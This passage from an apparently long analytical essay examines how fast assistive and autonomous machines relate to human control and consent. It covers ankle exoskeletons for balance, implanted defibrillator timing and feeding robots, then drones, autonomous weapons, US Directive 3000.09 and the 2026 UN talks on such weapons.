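The calf muscles' automatic response to a jerk of the floor, described earlier, takes about 130 milliseconds (ms) to produce a useful corrective force at the ankle. In *Exoskeletons need to react faster than physiological responses to improve standing balance*, Beck, Shepherd and colleagues (2023) expected an exoskeleton to help most if it pushed at the same time as the body's own response, because an earlier push would keep the calf muscle from stretching, and the reflex depends partly on signals from that stretch.

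Ten healthy adults, aged 26 on average, stood in motorised boots with their arms crossed on a platform that jerked backwards, tipping them forwards. In some trials the boots began to press the toes down 68 ms after the platform moved, and in others after 171 ms. Both pushes rose to 30 newton metres within 50 ms and faded over the next 150 ms. In the remaining trials the boots did almost nothing. The order was random, with forward jerks mixed in, and an algorithm adjusted how far the platform moved to find the distance at which each person lost balance half the time.

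Without help, that distance averaged 23.3 cm. The early push raised it by 9%, or about 2 cm, but the late push made no significant difference. The analysis leaves out one volunteer, who had started to crouch before the platform moved.

Timing matters so much because a tipping body gathers speed. In the upside-down pendulum model used earlier to measure balance, the imbalance is the distance between the point where the ground holds the body up and the point *x* + *v*/√(*g*/*l*) that the body is heading for. If nothing corrects it, after *t* seconds it has multiplied by

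$$e^{t\sqrt{g/l}}$$

For a pendulum 1.0 m long, the imbalance grows by about 38% in the 103 ms between the two pushes, even without counting the platform's further movement. The late push therefore had more to correct with the same strength.

The early push cut the calf muscle's peak stretch by 76%, but the reflex that followed was only 18% weaker. Beck and colleagues conclude that the nervous system responds mainly to the movement of the whole body rather than to one joint. They acknowledge that their timings are estimates, and that a late push better aligned with the reflex might have helped.

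Tagliaferri and Kang (2026) arrived at a similar timing with a different method in *Learning Ankle Exoskeleton Control for Reactive Standing Balance Through Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation*. They trained a controller on a simulated person and rewarded it for keeping that person steady, without telling it when to push. On real boots, it began to push after 87 ms on average. With its help, five healthy adults withstood platform movements 11.8% larger, although these boots could push only about half as hard as Beck's. The simulation had predicted a gain of 4%, so it was a better guide to timing than to the size of the benefit.

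A stronger push doesn't always help more. In *More isn't always better*, Kim, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) used data from the same larger study as Beck. An early push of 15 newton metres reduced the sway of all ten volunteers, by 7% on average. When the push doubled, five swayed even less, three stayed about the same and two got worse. People who did well on a balance beam tended to gain least from the stronger push, perhaps because it disturbed a response that was already good. With only ten people, though, this pattern could be chance.

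### From standing to walking

A walker's balance depends on where the next foot lands, so a good push is harder to design. Tagliaferri and Kang (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Parameters for Enhancing Gait Stability*, made eight healthy adults slip on a treadmill 112 times each while a hip exoskeleton pushed the slipping leg back with varying strength and duration. When a strong push lasted half as long as the slip, it threw the trunk forward and left people less steady than they were without the device. Pushes lasting about a whole stride steadied them. A controller designed to save energy in ordinary walking was no better than no device.

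With each person's best setting, the swing in the body's rotation was 27% smaller than without the exoskeleton. This figure overstates the benefit, because the team picked the best of 25 settings after seeing the results, and part of any gain found that way is luck. The treadmill also triggered the exoskeleton directly, 10 ms after each slip began, whereas a device on an icy pavement would have to detect the slip itself.

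Imitating the body's own response can help walkers too. *Assisting walking balance using a bio-inspired exoskeleton controller* (Afschrift, van Asseldonk and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller that adjusts its push to how far the body's speed is from normal, as the ankle muscles do. Twelve healthy adults walked slowly while a robot shoved or pulled them at the waist. After pulls, their bodies strayed 18% less than when the same controller didn't make this adjustment. After shoves they strayed 9% less, but no less than when the exoskeleton was nearly passive. In *Assisting Global Balance Recovery Responses During Perturbed Walking with Ankle Exoskeletons* (Afschrift, Van Asseldonk and colleagues, 2024), ten people used a controller that copied only the slower, whole-body part of the response. Their muscles worked 19% less after pulls than with a nearly passive device, and 7.5% less after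 shoves, though the second result could be chance.

These results conflict with Beck's less than they seem to, because Beck measured how big a push the wearer could recover from. A device that shares the work of recovering can save effort without raising that limit.

The best setting also differs from person to person, and finding it is unpleasant. In *A Personalized Dynamic Balance Evaluation Paradigm for Hip Exoskeleton-Assisted Walking* (Chen, Akinniyi and Zhang, 2026), three young adults each went through 224 slips to compare 46 settings. Few frail people could go through even a quarter of those slips. The study's statistical method narrowed the likely best to between one and five settings per person, which could shorten future searches.

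### Older people, stroke and artificial knees

As in most balance experiments, nearly all these volunteers were young and healthy. Raz (2025) notes that researchers don't yet know how older people's weaker ankles interact with a boot's push, and that unbalancing older people in experiments is expensive and risky. Where makers give a figure, the devices in these walking and standing studies weigh about 3 to 6 kg. A healthy student hardly notices that weight for an hour, but an 80-year-old would have to wear it all day.

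After a stroke, many people have one weak side and tend to fall sideways. Archangeli, Gunnell and colleagues (2026), in *Exoskeleton frontal and sagittal plane hip torque improves propulsion and transient stability*, tested a hip exoskeleton on eight people with such weakness, seven of them after a stroke. When it began pushing their legs apart without warning, their steps became 5 cm wider and their margin of stability grew by 3.9 cm on the weak side and 1.4 cm on the other. However, no one tried to make them fall during the test, and they held a handrail lightly. According to the paper, exoskeletons had not previously improved stability in people with this condition. Veeva's listing for a planned trial of 21 stroke patients, *Exoskeleton for balance*, warns that forces meant to assist their walking can have unexpected bad effects.

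*Assisting Standing Balance Recovery for Parkinson’s Patients with a Lower-Extremity Exoskeleton Robot* (2024) reports that an exoskeleton with pressure sensors in its insoles helped people with Parkinson's disease recover from pushes while standing. But *Design and Testing of a Wearable Lower-Limb Exoskeleton for Investigating Falls Prevention* (2026) casts doubt on waiting for a loss of balance before helping, because catching a real fall may take forces and speeds too high to be safe.

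Artificial legs already react this fast in daily life, by bracing instead of pushing. The C-Leg, a prosthetic knee made by the German company Ottobock, measures its angle and load at least 50 times a second. It stays stiff unless the sensors show a normal step, so if the toe catches on a kerb, the knee resists bending and supports the wearer. In a 2008 study by Jason Kahle and colleagues, 19 people who changed from a purely mechanical knee to a C-Leg reported 64% fewer falls. They knew which knee they were wearing and counted the falls themselves, so the true effect may be smaller. The great advantage of bracing by default over using a motor is that a false alarm can only make the leg stiff for a moment.

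### A finger that moves early

These balance experiments don't show whether people felt they had saved themselves. The best evidence comes from a much simpler movement. Electrical muscle stimulation passes a small current through electrodes on the skin and makes the muscle underneath contract, whether or not the person intends to move. In *Preemptive Action* (2019), Shunichi Kasahara, Jun Nishida and Pedro Lopes asked volunteers to tap a screen as soon as a target appeared, while electrodes on the forearm could make the finger tap first. They varied the delay before the current and asked people how much they felt they had made the tap themselves.

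People tapped fastest when the current came almost immediately after the target appeared, but they felt that the machine had made those taps. When the current came about 160 ms after the target, they tapped some 80 ms sooner than they could alone and still largely felt that the tap was their own. By then they had seen the target and were about to move, so the muscle twitch matched a movement they already intended. The sense of agency faded gradually as the current came earlier, so a designer can give up some of it to gain speed.

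This range of timings may also matter for learning. In a 2021 follow-up by Kasahara and colleagues, people trained with a current that came 40 ms before their own reaction. After the electrodes came off, they reacted about 8 ms faster than they had before training. Training with a current that came immediately, or after their own reaction, gave no such gain.

But everyone in the 2019 experiment wanted to tap, and the machine made them tap. Daisuke Tajima and colleagues objected in 2022 that real systems can't predict a user's touches that well and will sometimes force a movement the user did not intend. As with the drivers in the overtaking experiment, the feeling of control was weak evidence of actual control, because people felt a tap was their own even though a computer had set its timing.

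Beck's early push came about 60 ms before the ankle's own force, which is within the lead that people accepted for a finger tap. That doesn't show that the push felt like the person's own action, because a tap, unlike a balance reflex, carries out a decision. But someone who recovers from a jerk unaided hasn't decided anything either. If that reflex counts as the person's own, it is hard to say why help that serves the same end should not.

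### How long a defibrillator should wait

An implanted defibrillator sits under the skin, with a wire into the heart, and times the gaps between heartbeats. If the heart races for long enough, the device either paces it slightly faster than the racing rhythm for a few beats, which often stops the dangerous rhythm painlessly, or charges for several seconds and delivers a shock. In ventricular fibrillation, the main chambers quiver instead of pumping. The patient passes out within about ten seconds, and each minute without a shock or chest compressions lowers the chance of survival by roughly 7 to 10%. The device therefore has more time to act than an automatic brake, but the patient is unconscious for most of that time and can't take part.

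Doctors once set these devices to act almost immediately. Arthur Moss and colleagues tested that habit in MADIT-RIT, a trial they published in 2012, with 1,500 patients who had weak hearts but no history of dangerous rhythms. They assigned each patient at random to one of three settings and followed them for 1.4 years on average:

| Setting | When the device treats | Patients treated unnecessarily | Patients who died |
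|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 170–199 beats a minute for 2.5 s, or 200 and above for 1 s | 20% | 6.6% |
| High rate only | 200 and above for 2.5 s | 4% | 3.2% |
| Longer delay | 170–199 for 60 s, 200–249 for 12 s, or 250 and above for 2.5 s | 5% | 4.3% |

The unnecessary treatments, mostly pacing, were for hearts racing because of exertion or a fault in the upper chambers. Treatment for rhythms that came from the main chambers also fell, from 22% of patients to 9% and 6% on the restrained settings. These patients did not faint significantly more often, so many of those rhythms must have stopped by themselves.

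The fall in deaths is less certain than the fall in unnecessary treatment. Only 71 patients died, and the difference between the longer delay and the conventional setting could be due to chance. The trial also can't show why fewer died, though one possible reason is that pacing can turn a harmless fast rhythm into a dangerous one. The devices' manufacturer paid for the trial.

Even so, the trial is the clearest demonstration in this field that a machine can act too soon. It supports making the device wait, as the F-16's dive recovery waits until a competent pilot would have acted, but here the delay gives the heart time to recover. Whether a machine should wait depends on what happens during the delay. Many fast heart rhythms end without treatment, whereas a stumble gets worse by about a third every tenth of a second.

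### When the user moves suddenly

With a feeding robot, the sudden movement comes from the user instead. Some people can't lean forward, so the robot has to put the food inside their mouth. Rajat Kumar Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *Feel the Bite*, distinguish four kinds of contact. The fork may brush the mouth by accident, a muscle spasm may jerk the head against it, the tongue may guide it, or the person may bite. A robot that retreated from every contact, as many workshop arms do, would pull the fork away just as someone bit down on it. Their robot uses its sensors to identify the kind of contact and responds accordingly. It fed 13 people with different disabilities, who rated it as comfortable and safe.

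A robot that lifts people can't use the workshop responses either. Robear, a research robot that Japan's RIKEN institute presented in 2015, could carry a patient from a bed to a wheelchair in its arms. If such a robot went limp at an unexpected force, a patient held 60 cm up would hit the floor 0.35 s later. If it froze, a patient who panicked would be stuck in the air. The safest response is usually to keep holding the patient, yield slightly to their movement, and lower them slowly, so the robot needs information about where it can set them down.

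A powered wheelchair user's spasm can push the joystick. Software can ignore such jerks by waiting to see whether a command lasts, but at 1.5 m/s a wait of 0.3 s carries the chair another 0.45 m, possibly over a kerb. A sensible design obeys stop commands immediately and delays only commands to speed up. However, a hard stop can throw someone with weak trunk muscles out of the seat. Braking gently at 1 m/s² from that speed takes 1.1 m, against 0.4 m at 3 m/s², so a chair that brakes gently has to detect obstacles almost three times as far away.

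Engineers often solve such conflicts by blending the user's command with the machine's. Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 papers on shared control, and 49 were about assistive robots, more than any other application. But in 41 of the 195, fewer than two people tried the system.

### How much control people want

In a 2012 study by Dae-Jin Kim and colleagues, people with spinal cord injuries picked up objects with a robot arm, either steering it themselves or letting it work automatically. The automatic arm took less effort, but the people who steered were more satisfied. Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2020) found that people with limited mobility did not prefer a partly autonomous feeding robot to one that left more of the task to them.

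Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, separated two things that such comparisons usually mix, namely whether the robot acts by itself and who told it what to do. They showed 21 young adults descriptions of four household robots and asked how much in control each would make them feel. On a scale from 1 to 5, their statistical model gives these ratings:

| Robot | Sense of agency |
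|---|---|
| The user steers it remotely | 3.4 |
| It acts alone, as the user has taught it | 2.5 |
| It acts alone, as the manufacturer programmed it | 1.5 |
| A hired operator steers it remotely | 1.4 |

Having an outsider in charge lowered the ratings more than autonomy did. This favours the fourth view, that people should decide before the event, provided the user is the one who decides. A therapist who sets an exoskeleton's push without asking the wearer is like the manufacturer in this table.

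Participants also wanted more control as the stakes rose. They were happy for a robot to water plants on its own, but most wanted to steer it themselves when it prepared a snack for a child with allergies. Fast assistance conflicts with this preference because the riskiest moments often leave no time to steer. The participants had time to steer in every scenario, were all between 18 and 34, and judged robots they had only read about and seen on video. Yang and colleagues say that researchers need to repeat the work with disabled people.

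### Consent given once

Supporters of consent in advance point to the defibrillator, which patients choose while well because nobody can ask them during the emergency. The same argument covers a balance exoskeleton, since it competes with a reflex and doesn't take away a decision the wearer would otherwise have made. Some of Yang's participants said that choosing to buy and use a robot would itself make them feel responsible for what it did.

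Opponents answer that people's wishes change while the settings stay the same. In a 2004 study by Nathan Goldstein and colleagues, relatives of 100 patients who had died with a defibrillator recalled a discussion about switching it off in only 27 cases. Eight patients received a shock in the last minutes of their lives. They had consented to the device to live longer, and it was still operating under that consent when they were dying of something else.

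A second objection is that the machine may misread what the person is trying to do. Yang and colleagues cite "robot-mediated paternalism", in which a robot acts for a user's supposed benefit although the user may not know or share its aim. Someone who drops into a chair or lunges for a falling glass moves abruptly on purpose, and a device tuned to catch falls early may push against them. Agreeing once to be caught during a fall doesn't obviously include agreeing to be pushed during a deliberate movement.

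People can realistically control a device at every moment when the task can wait. A feeding robot, for example, can hold the fork outside the mouth until the person opens it. A stumble happens too fast for this, and requiring such control would leave the person without help. In that case, it is better to require consent that the wearer can renew. The wearer would choose how readily the device acts, have an off switch within reach, and review the settings after the first activation and whenever their health changes. This gives up some protection, because a person frightened by one false push may switch off a device that would have saved them later.

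### A year at home

Evidence is missing on whether exoskeletons reduce falls in people's homes. About one in three people over 65 falls each year, according to *Design and Testing of a Wearable Lower-Limb Exoskeleton for Investigating Falls Prevention*. A year-long trial would need about 310 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 33% to 23% in the share of people who fall. One group would wear an active exoskeleton, and the other would wear the same device set never to push. Researchers would count falls, false pushes, and the hours that people chose to wear the device.

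The same trial could test whether consenting once is enough. Researchers would ask the wearers for their preferred settings before they had felt a push, after the first real one, and at the end of the year. If hardly anyone changed their mind, consent given once would look adequate for this kind of help. If many did, particularly after false pushes, their initial consent would be a poor record of what they wanted.

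A smaller laboratory experiment could connect the balance results with those on muscle stimulation. A team would vary the start of the push between 50 and 170 ms, measure how far the platform could move before people lost their balance, and ask after each trial whether they had saved themselves or the boots had. In some trials, people would crouch or step quickly on purpose and receive a push they did not need. If one timing protects people and still feels like their own recovery, designers could provide both. If the most protective pushes feel foreign, wearers could decide how much of that feeling to accept in order to keep their balance through a few more centimetres of platform movement.

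## Drones: can limits set before launch replace control in flight?

Someone wearing an exoskeleton can switch it off between steps, but a drone's operator may be kilometres away and can lose contact in mid-flight, after which nobody can switch the drone off. Drone use fits all four views: some pilots steer by video, some share the controls with software, some racing drones fly themselves, and some armed drones act within limits that a commander chose before launch.

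### Flying by delayed video

A pilot who flies a drone by video sees each picture late, because the drone has to record, compress and send it, and the pilot's command then takes time to travel back. Good equipment at short range keeps the total delay below a tenth of a second. A signal that goes through a geostationary satellite, 35,786 km up, takes 0.24 s each way at the speed of light, so the pilot sees the effect of a command at least 0.48 s after giving it. Compression and relays add more. This is why the US Air Force has long used a separate crew near the runway, with a direct radio link, to take off and land its large drones.

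Suppose a pilot has to move a hovering drone 1 m sideways to centre it over a landing pad. The pilot moves it at 1 m/s and stops when the screen shows it in the centre. If the total delay is 0.5 s, the drone is by then half a metre past the centre. The pilot steers back and overshoots again. A simple model of this assumes that the pilot moves the drone faster the further off-centre it looks:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k\,x(t-\tau)$$

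Here *x* is the distance from the centre of the pad, *τ* is the total delay, and *k* is how sharply the pilot corrects. If *kτ* is greater than π/2 (about 1.57), each swing is bigger than the last. The pilot can safely correct at up to about 15 m/s for each metre of error with a delay of 0.1 s, but only up to about 3 m/s with a delay of 0.5 s. The drone's inertia lowers both limits.

Pilots can avoid the swings by correcting gently, but this takes longer. In still air they can also move a little and wait for the video to catch up, as operators of early remote manipulators did, but a gust near a wall may push the drone into it while the pilot waits.

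### Guessing which pad the pilot wants

Landing is hard even without a delay. A pilot standing at a distance can't easily judge how far away the drone is, and air from the rotors bounces off the ground and unsettles the drone. In a 2023 study, Kal Backman, Dana Kulić and Hoam Chung built a shared-control assistant, which adds its own commands to the pilot's. It uses two cameras that also measure depth. During the approach, it has to infer which of several platforms the pilot is aiming for.

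The team trained the assistant by trial and error in simulation, with artificial pilots who differed in skill, speed, aggressiveness and willingness to accept its help. Then 28 people tried to land a real drone, and they succeeded in 51.4% of attempts without the assistant and 98.2% with it. Even beginners did better with its help than the most experienced participants did without it.

This is a much bigger gain than steering guidance has given drivers. The software's task was easier in one respect, because every participant wanted to land on one of the platforms. A pilot who wanted to land on the bare floor might have had to work against the assistant, like the operator in the earlier example who steers towards a customer instead of a gate. Hovering also helps, because it gives the software time to work out what the pilot wants, so a wrong first guess need not cause a crash.

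### Racing without a pilot

In drone racing, pilots wearing video goggles fly small drones through a series of gates. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported in 2023 that their autonomous drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its fastest race was about half a second quicker than the best human time. Of its ten defeats, four came from collisions with the opponent, two from hitting a gate, and four from being slower.

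Swift raced indoors on a track it had trained for. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won a competition in Abu Dhabi against other autonomous drones and then beat three human world champions in a knockout. It used a single camera and reached about 100 km/h. At the next championship there, in January 2026, the human champion MinChan Kim narrowly won a best-of-nine match against an autonomous drone, so the best people and machines were still close on this kind of track.

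But nobody could usefully supervise such a drone. Expert pilots take about 0.22 s to turn what they see into a command, and a drone flying at 100 km/h covers 6.1 m in that time. Swift took 0.04 s, in which the drone covers 1.1 m. A supervisor would also have to decide that the software was wrong before correcting it, often with the next gate only a few metres away.

Even an emergency stop needs preparation, because a drone keeps moving after its motors are cut. At 100 km/h and 3 m above the ground, it falls for 0.78 s and lands up to 22 m further on. Organisers therefore decide before an autonomous flight where the drone may fall, and protect spectators with nets and empty space.

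### One person with many drones

An operator can look after several drones if each needs attention only now and then. Suppose that a drone needs *a* seconds of attention, then manages by itself for *b* seconds, and that the operator can be busy for at most a share *u* of the time. The number of drones is

$$n = \frac{u\,(a+b)}{a}$$

If each drone needs 10 s of attention and can then fly alone for 60 s, this gives seven drones for an operator who never rests. But operators start to do worse well before they run out of time. In a 2007 study, Missy Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight to new targets while also handling other tasks. Those with 16 missiles did significantly worse than those with 8 or 12 and knew less about what was going on. The results suggested that performance drops once people are busy more than about 70% of the time.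 At that limit, the operator in the example can handle four drones.

One person can direct much larger groups if each drone needs far less attention. In field exercises run by the US defence research agency DARPA, Julie Adams and colleagues measured the workload of commanders who each directed as many as 110 drones, 30 ground vehicles and 50 simulated vehicles. The commanders gave orders to groups, such as "watch this building", and software worked out which vehicle went where. Their estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and they completed their missions.

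These commanders could not know what each vehicle was doing. A commander who has ten minutes to supervise 100 drones can give each one 6 s. If all 100 report a possible target within the same minute, the commander has 0.6 s per decision, which is enough to press a button but not to examine a picture. An army that requires approval of every target therefore has to keep its groups small, accept delays or let commanders approve targets without examining them.

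Drone groups used in combat have been small so far. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units had used a company's software for group attacks more than 100 times, usually with three drones and at most eight. Soldiers assigned a target area, and the drones coordinated when each would strike. A crew of three could do work that had needed nine people.

### When the link fails during an attack

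Drones have become one of the main weapons of the war in Ukraine. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports an estimate that they cause about 70% of Russian casualties. Many are cheap, and pilots fly them into their targets by video. The link often fails near the end of the flight, because of jamming or because the drone drops so low that the ground blocks the signal. Some drones therefore let the pilot mark a target on the screen, and software then tracks it in the camera picture and steers the rest of the way.

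The difficulty here differs from that of the automatic brake. If a drone flying at 30 m/s loses its link 300 m from the target, it has 10 s left, time enough for most people to notice an ambulance pulling up and break off. The pilot can't do this because the picture has gone, not because people are slow. The four views lead to different rules for those ten seconds:

| View | What happens when the link fails | Main drawback |
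|---|---|---|
| A person must be able to step in | The drone breaks off | Jamming defeats the attack |
| The machine acts alone | The drone flies on to the marked target | Nobody can call it off |
| Person and machine steer together | Sharing ends, so another rule has to take over | It gives no answer for the last seconds |
| People decide beforehand | The drone follows the order given for that place and time | The situation may have changed |

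Jamming doesn't always force an army to choose between autonomy and a failed mission. Since 2024, Russian and Ukrainian forces have used drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. Jammers can't affect the fibre, so the pilot can see and steer until impact, though the spool adds weight and the fibre can snag or break.

The best-known figures on the benefit of automatic guidance come from Kateryna Bondar's 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank. She estimated that automatic guidance raised the share of attacks that hit from 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. These are field estimates, not results of a controlled trial, and the hits can include strikes on the wrong target.

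Fewer weapons choose targets without a person marking them first. UN experts reported in 2021 that a Turkish-made drone able to do this had been used in Libya in 2020, but they did not establish that it had killed anyone while choosing its own targets. Activists cited in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* say that drones able to strike independently have been used in some conflicts, but not widely.

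There are no reliable public figures on how often either kind of drone attacks the wrong person or object. Such figures are hard to collect during fighting, and some programmes may not be trying to collect them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor them continuously after deployment. The projects included targeting and surveillance tools as well as weapons, and some were at an early stage.

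### Seconds to stop an incoming drone

Defenders have little time. Suppose a sensor detects a small drone 300 m away, approaching at 30 m/s, and the defence has to hit it at least 50 m out. That leaves 8.3 s to identify it, aim and fire. A trained operator who only has to approve the shot might manage this for one drone. If ten arrive together, the operator has 0.8 s for each.

Many automatic defences therefore fire unless an operator stops them, as Patriot does in automatic mode. Ships have carried guns that can work this way since around 1980. Air defence is the military use best suited to letting a machine act alone, because the target is usually an object in the air and the defenders know the place they are protecting.

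Identification is still a problem, as the Patriot shootdowns showed, and human approval doesn't solve it. In February 2024 the German frigate *Hessen* fired two missiles over the Red Sea at a drone that turned out to be American, and the drone survived only because of technical faults. That December the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that its crew had mistaken for an incoming missile. Both aviators survived. Navies don't publish how often their automatic modes fire at the wrong target, so outsiders can't tell whether people or machines make more of these mistakes.

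US policy now favours speed. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order that asks for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days. The order also instructs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, but it does not change the rules on using these defences in operations. Weighing those risks is reasonable, and the same comparison shows whether waiting for a person is worthwhile. But it requires an estimate of how often the machine is wrong, and faster approval leaves less time to make one.

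### Target type, area and time

A commander might launch a drone with the order to attack any tank it finds within a certain area during the next half hour. The commander has chosen the type of target, the area and the time, but not the specific tank. Governments disagree about whether this is human control.

The military case for setting limits before launch begins with the law of war, which places duties on the people who plan and order attacks. A commander who knows the weapon and the area, and limits the weapon accordingly, has made a deliberate decision. Pilots and gunners have long used homing weapons that nobody can call back. *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt's chapter on writing down a machine's authority in advance, notes that armed forces have lawfully used software to control weapons for more than 40 years.

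The United States also objects to the word "control". Firlej and Taeihagh explain that US officials prefer "judgment" because they think "control" suggests a tool that depends on constant human input. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the ability to override the machine, from indirect control, which rests on justified trust in how the machine will perform. Choosing a target type, an area and a time relies mainly on indirect control.

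Speed and jamming are further arguments for autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) mentions the belief that autonomous weapons could operate where communications fail. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 warns that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

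The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, considers limits on an autonomous weapon's target type, area and duration necessary but not sufficient. It also wants people to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene and switch it off in time. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict well enough, and all those that target people.

Its main reason is that a lawful attack depends on facts that can change after launch. The tank's crew may have surrendered, or a family may be sheltering behind it. The commander has approved destroying tanks in general without judging whether this attack, with these people nearby, is justified. The problem is worse with human targets, because a wounded soldier is protected by law and may look much like one who is lying down to shoot. Campaigners such as Stop Killer Robots add that a machine should not decide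 who dies, however accurate it is.

A rough calculation shows how much the limits can achieve. Say that *d* civilian vehicles appear per square kilometre per hour, the drone searches an area *A* for a time *T*, and its software mistakes a share *f* of civilian vehicles for tanks. The expected number of mistakes is about

$$d \times A \times T \times f$$

With two vehicles per square kilometre per hour, an area of 10 km², half an hour and an error rate of 1%, the expected number of mistakes is 0.1 per launch, or one in ten launches. If the commander allows only 1 km² and six minutes, the same software would make 0.002 mistakes per launch, or one in 500 launches.

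The smaller figure depends on how well the commander knows the area. If civilians fleeing in 100 cars cross that square kilometre during the six minutes, the expected number of mistakes rises to one. An enemy can also disguise tanks as lorries or park them among civilians. The boundary that stops a stray rocket is easier to set because nobody is trying to defeat it.

Limits set before launch give a commander strong control for a few minutes when the target is a warship in open sea or a radar in an empty desert. They give weak control in a town, because the commander can't know who will be there when the drone attacks. The US approach leaves reviewers to judge when limits are enough, while the Red Cross wants binding rules to decide this. These cases don't establish either general position.

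### What US rules require

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must also complete an attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or request more input from an operator. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target.

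A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. So a drone that loses its link and flies on to the tank its pilot marked is semi-autonomous. If it is allowed to look for another tank of the same model instead, it is autonomous, even though the two drones could differ only in a software setting.

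A US directive normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before use in the field. It exempts defences that an operator supervises and that attack objects, not people, to protect places or vehicles from sudden or mass attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Even under US rules, then, a weapon for which people choose only the type of target, area and time needs this extra review unless it is exempt or the review is waived.

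This may change soon. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 5 June, ordered an updated directive within 90 days, by early September. According to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian report based on The Washington Post, no new version had appeared by the end of September. In early December the department's website still carried the 2023 text.

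Review before use also requires enough staff. The GAO found that the Pentagon office that helps staff follow the department's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. If people make judgements in the months before an attack instead of during it, understaffing at that stage weakens control, as a jammed link does in flight.

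### The Geneva talks

UN talks on these weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. RTVI reports that on the last day of a session in early September 2026, US and Russian diplomats got several requirements removed from the draft rules. One would have required a person to check targets chosen by AI before a strike, and others would have required weapons to work predictably and reliably. The draft was not binding, but it could have led to a treaty.

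The convention's review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), members agreed to spend two years drawing up an "instrument", with government experts to recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

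Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules on a short timetable and that the opponents included the United States, Russia and Israel. Experience of drone warfare doesn't by itself lead a government to oppose a treaty, since the Ukrainian news report *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (LB.ua, 2026) lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a protocol.

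### Counting the attacks that pilots call off

Part of the dispute is about facts that armies could check. Drone units already keep video of many attacks, so researchers with access could count how often a pilot marks a target and then breaks off because something new has come into view, such as a child or a raised white flag. If this happens in one attack in 20, letting drones finish without a link to the pilot gives up an important safeguard, but the safeguard matters much less if it happens in one in 5,000, at least with the targets those pilots were choosing.

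A second test would check whether commanders can predict what a drone will attack. On a large test range with tanks, tractors, ambulances and decoys, a commander would set the target type, area and time and make a prediction. An opposing team would then move vehicles around and try to fool the drone. To be 95% confident that wrong attacks occur in fewer than one launch in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 launches without a wrong attack. Most of these launches could be simulated if enough real flights confirmed that the simulation was accurate. The directive already requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt, so the Pentagon could publish its error rates without creating a new procedure.

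Such results could bring the two sides closer on weapons that attack tanks, radars or other drones. They would not settle whether a commander's legal duty to judge an attack ends at launch, which governments or courts have to decide. They also would not satisfy people who think a machine should never select a person to kill, because that objection doesn't depend on the error rate.
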